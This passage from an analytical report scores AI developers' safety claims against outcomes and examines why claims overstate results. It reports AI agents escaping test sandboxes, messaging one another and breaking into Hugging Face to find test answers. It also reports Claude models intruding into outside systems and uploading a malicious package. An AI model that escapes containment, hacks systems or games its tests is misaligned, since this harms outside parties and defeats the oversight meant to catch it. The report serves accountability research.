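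| IntelliVision, no racial or gender bias | error rates differed by sex and birthplace | fell short | a government test |
| Workado, 98% accurate | 53% | fell short | the product itself |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving, 85% fewer crashes | no fair comparison | untested | redacted crash reports |
| Waymo, fewer crashes than human drivers | 68% fewer | held | crash reports and mileage |
| Copilot, 55% faster | 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 | reversed for experienced programmers | a randomized trial |

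Whether a company tested its product before selling it does not distinguish the claims that held up from those that didn't. Epic tested its first model and GitHub ran a randomized experiment, but both tested under easier conditions than customers would face. Workado's detector apparently had the same problem with anything other than academic prose.

Openness is a better guide to whether a company's claim will hold up. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, and its claim held up. Openness may be more a sign of good results than a cause of them, since a company with a bad crash record would have little reason to volunteer its mileage, but it is useful to a buyer either way. It is not infallible, since IntelliVision's poor results were in a public government report while the company advertised the opposite.

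Epic kept the workings of its sepsis models private, but outsiders could test both versions because hospitals hold the patients' records and can see who developed sepsis. By the time Epic built the second model, people who had used the first had been publishing criticism of it for several years, and Epic fixed the faults they had identified. Similarly, NHTSA made its forecast for stability control after the technology had been in use for years.

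These nine claims cannot show how often AI companies are right, because they were chosen by people who thought them worth testing. Most claims are never tested outside the company. For example, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it had no mileage data.

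## Frontier AI developers' safety statements and what followed

A hospital can check a sepsis alarm against its own patients' records. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are harder for outsiders to check because they have no single use and the worst harms their developers discuss have never happened. The companies that build the most capable of these models, known as frontier developers, still publish many safety statements.

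When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that reports its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Anthropic also writes risk reports, which cover all its models over a period. It published the first in February 2026 and the second in August. A safety framework is a standing policy that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments that they would follow such frameworks. Companies also make claims in blog posts and interviews.

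System cards and risk reports mostly contain estimates of how dangerous a model is, which can turn out wrong, while frameworks mostly contain promises, which a company can break or withdraw before they come due. Withdrawing a promise in advance is a change of policy and not a breach, but it still lets down anyone who was relying on the promise.

### Which sentences can be scored

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It examines whether an outside reader could follow the reasoning from a test result to a danger threshold, then to a safeguard, and then to the decision to release the model. Readers can do this with the better documents, but the weaker ones state a polished conclusion without giving the rule used to reach it.

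To judge a claim later, a reader also needs to know what event would show it to be wrong. Few of the central claims in these documents make that clear.

| Model | Developer's claim | Could a later event refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | overall risk is medium, because of its score for persuasion | Hardly, since the label predicts no particular outcome |
| o1 (OpenAI) | the tests give only a lower bound on the risk | No, but outsiders could confirm it by drawing more ability out of the model |
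| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | it might have crossed a weapons threshold, so it ships with stricter protections | Yes, for the second half, since the protections either run or they don't |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | it reached none of Google's critical capability levels | Yes, if outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | the risk left after safeguards is acceptable for use in Meta AI | No, since "acceptable" names no outcome |

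Samadi rates Meta's report highly because it separates the model's risk before safeguards from its risk after them. Readers can follow that argument and still have no way to find out whether its conclusion was right.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which choose and carry out their own steps, and switched off some of the protections that normally stop them from hacking. The agents worked in an isolated computing environment, but they found previously unknown flaws in a service they could reach, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

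Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later and said so on 21 July. That first account (OpenAI, 2026) described the company's tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". On 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) added that OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox. OpenAI had overestimated how secure the sandbox was, but it published both descriptions after the sandbox had failed, so outsiders could not have checked them beforehand.

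The August account was also less flattering than the first. An internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, six weeks before the break-in. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published an independent investigation on the same day as the August account. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack.

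OpenAI protects its public products with filters and monitors much of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used neither safeguard in this test. Its statements to customers about ChatGPT could therefore be true even though the break-in happened, much as Midgley was right about refrigerators. OpenAI later calculated that its monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made both measurements itself after the break-in, so they are new claims by the developer.

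The Preparedness Framework does, however, cover OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.6 model "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), that rating should trigger protections against a model misbehaving in large-scale internal use. When critics raised the same point about an earlier model in February, OpenAI replied that the protections applied only to models that could work alone for long periods. The July agents worked alone for days. OpenAI conceded in August that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests. Whether a test counts as "use" is debatable, but OpenAI seems to have kept its promise only in part.

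It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept a second promise. It pledged that if a model reached the "Critical" level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading the July model qualified. He added that another part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the level had been reached. In August it described only its next generation, the Astra models, as possibly critical. It paused some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, so it did at least part of what the pledge required without agreeing that the pledge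 applied.

### Intrusions by other companies' models

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that the models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

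In February, Anthropic publicly rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior staff had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

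Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed an intrusion. Google confirmed one in September. Since several companies made the same mistake within a few months, developers in general seem to have overestimated how well their test environments would contain their newest models.

### Eleven months without filters

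When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore added stricter protections, including filters that block help with biological weapons.

Until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, as Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had not been screened in a way that could have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker. In a separate lapse, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos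 Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

Anthropic then used another Claude model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided the model flagged the right transcripts.

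The gap also led Anthropic to correct a risk estimate. In February it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms, and it has since changed that rating to "low". Rasmussen's team made the same kind of error in 1975, when it left out some of the ways a reactor could melt. Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

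Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have found this gap, and no law required the company to publish it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who closely follows AI companies' safety documents, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to disclose them all.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report also covered the risk that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI, perhaps faster than anyone can make it safe. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

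*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but someone who read only that sentence would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

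In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

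A second METR result, which people often cite as proof that the August sentence was false, measures something different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October, three months after the period covered by the August report. Most of the team judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The October finding is too uncertain and too late to overturn a claim about July, and the private report is much better evidence against that claim.

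Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

METR had also disputed an earlier argument, from Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) thought the report's argument about automated research did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do the whole job. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

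### Broken, disputed and withdrawn promises

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published one of the few safety thresholds with a number in it. In August 2025 it pledged not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, whose analysis draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, answers that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that chats. As Gallagher describes the rule, it had no exception for coding models, so this is the clearest broken promise of the period. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%.

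Vaguer promises led to disputes that nobody could settle. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Gallagher cites two outside readers, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who did not find it ambiguous.

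The same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and then that it had done additional ones. Those would meet the commitment, but Google did not publish them, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

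In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both reasons may be sincere, but competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the commitment.

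Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company currently believes that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anyone assessing the original commitment has to use the original wording, under which the threshold has probably been reached.

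The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pause commitments as well. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The grades reflect the reviewers' views, but anyone can check whether a published policy changed by comparing its old and new versions.

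### Twelve claims

These are the claims that can be checked in some way against a later event or an outside review. Each date is when the company made the claim or, for a standing promise, when the promise was tested.

| Date | Claim | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 runs with stricter weapons protections | filters off on contractor platforms for eleven months | fell short |
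| Aug 2025 | xAI: no deployment above 50% on a dishonesty test | released a model that scored 71.9% | broken promise |
| Oct 2025 | Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low" | no known catastrophe | cannot be scored |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: will pause if safeguards fall behind | removed the commitment | changed policy |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI: a "High" cyber rating brings misalignment safeguards | said the wording was ambiguous | disputed |
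| Feb 2026 | Google: new evaluations after a material improvement | said it had done them, published none | cannot be scored |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: risk from known biological weapons "very low" | Anthropic corrected it to "low" | wrong estimate |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: will halt development at "Critical" | partial pause, no ruling on the level | cannot be scored |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: tests run in a "highly isolated" environment | agents had already escaped | wrong estimate |
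| July 2026 | OpenAI: technical report "in the coming weeks" | published 26 August | held |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic: research not yet twice as fast | METR calculated 1.97 from private figures | understated |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic: low catastrophic risk from automated research | METR agreed | held so far |

The only claim that held without qualification was a promise to publish a document within weeks. The claim in the last row is a weaker success. METR examined the argument and accepted its conclusion, which is much stronger evidence than the company's word alone, but a later event could still prove it wrong.

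Several claims that a disaster is very unlikely have also gone uncontradicted. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. No such catastrophe is known, but a year without one is very weak evidence that the estimate was right. If "very low" meant one chance in 1,000 a year and "low" meant one in 100, a year without a catastrophe would have a probability of 99.9% under the first and 99% under the second. It would take about 77 such years for the record to become twice as likely under "very low" as under "low".

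Outside review is therefore the only practical check on such estimates. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was fairly favorable to the next sabotage assessment, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clearly represented but wanted more analysis in places.

### Warnings that came true

Developers also disclosed some of these dangers before they caused harm. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a researcher had challenged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and that the model had escaped and then gone further than asked by reaching the wider internet. Three months later, agents from OpenAI did something similar without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's decision to add protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure they were needed also looks right, given what it now believes its models can do.

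METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 21 of them from Anthropic's own system cards. METR gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In none of them had an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch them all "if applied". That condition was not met in July, when, by OpenAI's account, the monitor would have worked but nobody had turned it on for those tests.

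So the companies had useful warnings, some in their own publications. The incidents described in the system cards would have prepared a reader for the summer of 2026 better than the overall risk ratings.

### What outsiders get to see

A catalogue like METR's makes the company that discloses most look worst. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, but this is better evidence of how much its system cards disclose than of whether Claude misbehaves more than rival models. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

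California law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to report critical safety incidents, but only those that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the requirement also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by the time OpenAI came forward, so this incident would have become partly public anyway.

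Outside reviewers work on terms that the companies set. For the October assessment, METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR identified the important cuts and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A lighter review of the August report's section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions.

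Anthropic also asked Claude, its own model, to review a draft of part of the August report. Claude wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful, but that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had blacked out one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but left the incident out.

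Twelve claims over about 15 months are far too few to establish a base rate. Failures are probably overrepresented, as they were in *Late lessons from early warnings*, because critics and journalists noticed these twelve claims after something interesting had happened. But the table also omits any lapses that companies have kept to themselves.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Frontier developers have a better record when forecasting AI's abilities and revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that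 whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation may take years. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had argued for years that AI would advance quickly, so these results favor his view, but he reports his own forecasting errors and the benchmark scores are public.

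AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd. It found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, and that three of the four misses belonged to company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. However, the site collects the most prominent predictions, which make a poor sample. It also counts forecasts that came true late as misses, whereas Todd measures how late they were. Amodei's missed forecast was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, though Anthropic is an unusually keen user of AI. The two sets of results are compatible if leaders are often right about the direction of change and wrong about the date.

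A forecast from outside the companies showed a similar pattern. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast progress and found that actual progress was about 65% as fast, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Capability forecasts are easier to score than safety claims because they include a benchmark and a date. The leaders' errors were also modest, so outsiders should take seriously a warning that a model will soon be able to do something dangerous, while allowing for some delay. This record does not show that the same company's statements about its safeguards are equally reliable.

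Both errors made Anthropic look better, and they may even come from the same incentive. Fast progress attracts investors and customers, and leaders predicted slightly more of it than occurred. In a risk report, fast progress is a danger sign that can trigger obligations, and there Anthropic's public wording made its research sound a little slower than its private estimate did. Two examples are limited evidence, though, and in September Amodei publicly named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

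## Evidence on why claims and outcomes differ

Most of the errors in the record so far favoured whoever made the claim. Dishonesty sometimes explains this pattern, but honest developers can produce it too. A claim can be more favourable than the result in at least six ways, and each leaves traces that an outsider can look for.

### Picking the best-looking option

Suppose a company tests 100 candidate drugs, designs or AI models and sells the one with the best result. Suppose also that the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that each test adds random noise with the same standard deviation. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner's measured effect is about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.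 Half of the variance in the measurements comes from noise, so the winner's true effect is on average only half as large, about 1.8.

Nobody at this company lied, and every test was unbiased. The winner won partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky, and customers don't get the luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that keep adopting their own best-scoring changes, derives the general rule:

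real lead = measured lead × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of noise).

| Candidates | Spread of the noise | Winner looks like | Winner really is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Testing more candidates leads to a better product, but it also widens the gap between the product's test result and its true value. The best result in the table, 5.6, comes from the noisiest test, and four-fifths of it is luck. The gap appears even when no candidate has any value. In an example quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, but the highest of their estimates averages 0.85.

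Petroleum engineers named this the winner's curse because the company that most overestimated the oil tended to win auctions for drilling rights. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

Developers can make a model look better than it is by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers scored between them. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Some developers could test versions privately and choose which score to publish, and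 Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in 2025. If those 27 versions had been equally good, with the same margin of error, the best would have scored about 20 points too high. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but their test of identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Meta.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The top two of 173 entries each solved 79.2% of the tasks, a score that was probably about 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries scored too close to the top for a 500-task test to separate them.

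Outsiders can ask how many versions a developer tried and whether the published figure comes from the same test used to choose the best one. Anyone with the raw results can also measure the error that this selection causes. Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top score was off by an average of 2.4 points.

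### Sincere optimism

The planning fallacy is a form of optimism in which people underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked university students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days but took 56. Even their average estimate for the case where everything went as badly as possible, 49 days, was too short.

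People kept underestimating how long their own tasks would take, despite past delays, because they mostly imagined their plan unfolding and hardly used their own experience. When they did recall a past delay, they put it down to something unlikely to recur. They did not underestimate how long other people would take. *Backward planning* notes that later studies have found the bias in household, academic and paid work.

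Having a stake also distorts judgment. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They randomly assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked both to guess what the judge had awarded. Accurate guesses earned a small bonus, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Plaintiffs still guessed about $14,500 more than defendants, in a case worth at most $100,000. In a follow-up, 28% of pairs failed to settle if they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% if they learned them afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how they read the evidence.

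*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* finds, from existing experiments, that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly increases it. A start-up raising money is closer to the second case. Estimating as a group may not reduce the bias. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people who estimated a completion time together focused on their skills and their team-mates' abilities. The researchers suggested collecting individual forecasts instead.

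Most of this evidence comes from students predicting small things, so it is a weak basis for estimating a reactor designer's error rate. Two cases from the record are closer to the situation of developers. The programmers in METR's study were experienced and had nothing to sell, but they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The investigators who tested the heart-rhythm drugs were so sure the drugs would do no harm that they planned a statistical test that could detect only a benefit.

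When developers risk their own money or safety on a claim, that is good evidence that they believe it, but little evidence that it is true. Midgley inhaled his refrigerant in front of an audience. Pfizer gave torcetrapib to thousands of patients in a trial that could end the drug's development, and it did.

### Deliberate misstatement

The best-known argument that forecasters lie concerns transport projects. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 such projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

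"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) concludes that lying best explains why cost estimates for transport projects tend to be too low. Honest technical mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, but underestimates were much more common. Forecasters who were merely optimistic would learn from experience, but estimates were as bad at the end of a 70-year period as at the start. An underestimate also helps to get a project approved, and forecasters are rarely penalized for it.

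Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau found a hole in the first step. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for Swedish funds, treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth, and added random errors with no bias in either direction. Then they "built" the 100 proposals that looked like the best value. Proposals with accidentally low cost estimates were more likely to be among them, so the chosen projects overran. Errors with a spread of 30% produced an average overrun of about 15%, and errors with a spread of 50% produced about 30%. This is the winner's curse again, and it fits most of the overrun that Flyvbjerg found. The overruns in his sample had a spread of 39 percentage points, for which the Swedish simulation would give an overrun somewhere above 20%. (The comparison is rough, since the spread among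 projects that were built differs from the spread among all proposals, and the result depends on how many proposals the government rejects.)

Selection could also explain why nobody learned from past overruns. A forecaster whose errors average zero over all proposals has no bias to correct, yet will see overruns on the ones that go ahead. The better record of roads could reflect either less deliberate bias or less selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that promoters of American roads have less reason to shade their figures because most of the money is handed out by formula, but less competition for money also means less selection.

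Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, which seems right. The statistics cannot show intent. The direct evidence comes from Martin Wachs, a planning researcher who interviewed people who had worked on American transit forecasts. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" the numbers to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost and raised its passenger numbers to please an elected official. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rely heavily on these interviews, but concede that Wachs's sample was small and that their own study is not final proof.

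A second group of critics objected to the measurements. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to count overruns from the signing of the contract, which makes them smaller. The date of the decision is a better baseline for judging an advance claim, because people relied on the estimate made at that time. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, also argued that the planning fallacy, as an explanation of overruns, rests on methodological artifacts.

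Flyvbjerg has moved towards explaining cost underestimates by both deliberate misrepresentation and honest misjudgment. In 2002 he rejected optimism as a main cause. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, call behavioural bias the root cause and describe the underestimates as both deliberate and unintentional. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he expects political motives to dominate in large projects, with honest misjudgment probably present too. According to Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2013), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, the Sydney Opera House's budget of 7 million Australian dollars, for example, was set low to win approval before an election. A reduced version of the design cost 102 million.

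Unlike statistics, internal documents can show intent, because they record what somebody knew on a particular date. In 1976 Ernest Pepples, a lawyer for the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that in most cases people who smoked filter cigarettes got at least as much tar and nicotine as they would from regular ones. The industry went on using readings from smoking machines to market light brands for decades. In 2014, after outside tests had found that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, one of its managers in America wrote to a colleague, "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is." The company pleaded guilty in 2017.

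Internal documents can mislead too. A Boeing pilot wrote in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about the 737 MAX's software, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. Such documents also can't be used to estimate how common lying is, because courts usually obtain them only when someone already suspects it.

Outsiders without access to a developer's files can still look for signs that a claim may be unreliable. One is that the developer refuses a financial risk that would be small if the claim were true, as reactor vendors did when India asked them to accept some liability. Another is that an estimate changed without any new data, especially if it changed after a superior saw it.

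### Tests that differ from use

Every test covers a particular group of users, operators and conditions, and developers tend to choose ones that let the product perform at its best. For example, fewer than 1 in 100 women who take the contraceptive pill exactly as directed become pregnant within a year, compared with about 7 in 100 typical users. A manufacturer that quoted only the first figure would be accurate about perfect use but would understate the risk of pregnancy for typical users.

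The gap grows when developers can prepare for the test. Using a fixed training budget, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model, varying the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena conversations. Raising that share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, but brought little benefit on other tasks. They also warn that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the one released to the public. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second, but Meta's public version ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it.

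Volkswagen is an extreme case of test results differing from results in real use. Its engineers' software recognized the official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. That was fraud, but smoking machines and the European formula for plug-in hybrids also produced results that didn't match real use, though nobody programmed them to.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The model predicted how much each patient would cost and used that to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but had not noticed that using cost introduced it. Boeing's argument for the new 737 MAX software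 had a similar flaw. According to the paper, the company told regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, though it worked differently in the MAX.

Checking a result on held-out data, the standard correction for selection bias, may not prevent inflated estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which analysts use a predictive model to choose the best treatment. The model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from a randomized experiment, and the analysts check their result on held-out data. But the model's errors are largest where there is little data, and the search for the best treatment leads there. In the extreme case, none of the promised gain is real. The example is artificial, but any company that uses a model trained on ordinary conditions to find an exceptional product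 has the same problem.

Outsiders can see that a product's performance depends on the conditions of use when its results vary between sites. Epic's first sepsis model scored from 0.47 to 0.83 depending on the hospital, so a buyer could not have predicted its performance from a single figure. If results differ that much, the conditions matter more than the average, and a claim that doesn't state them is incomplete.

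### Changed behaviour

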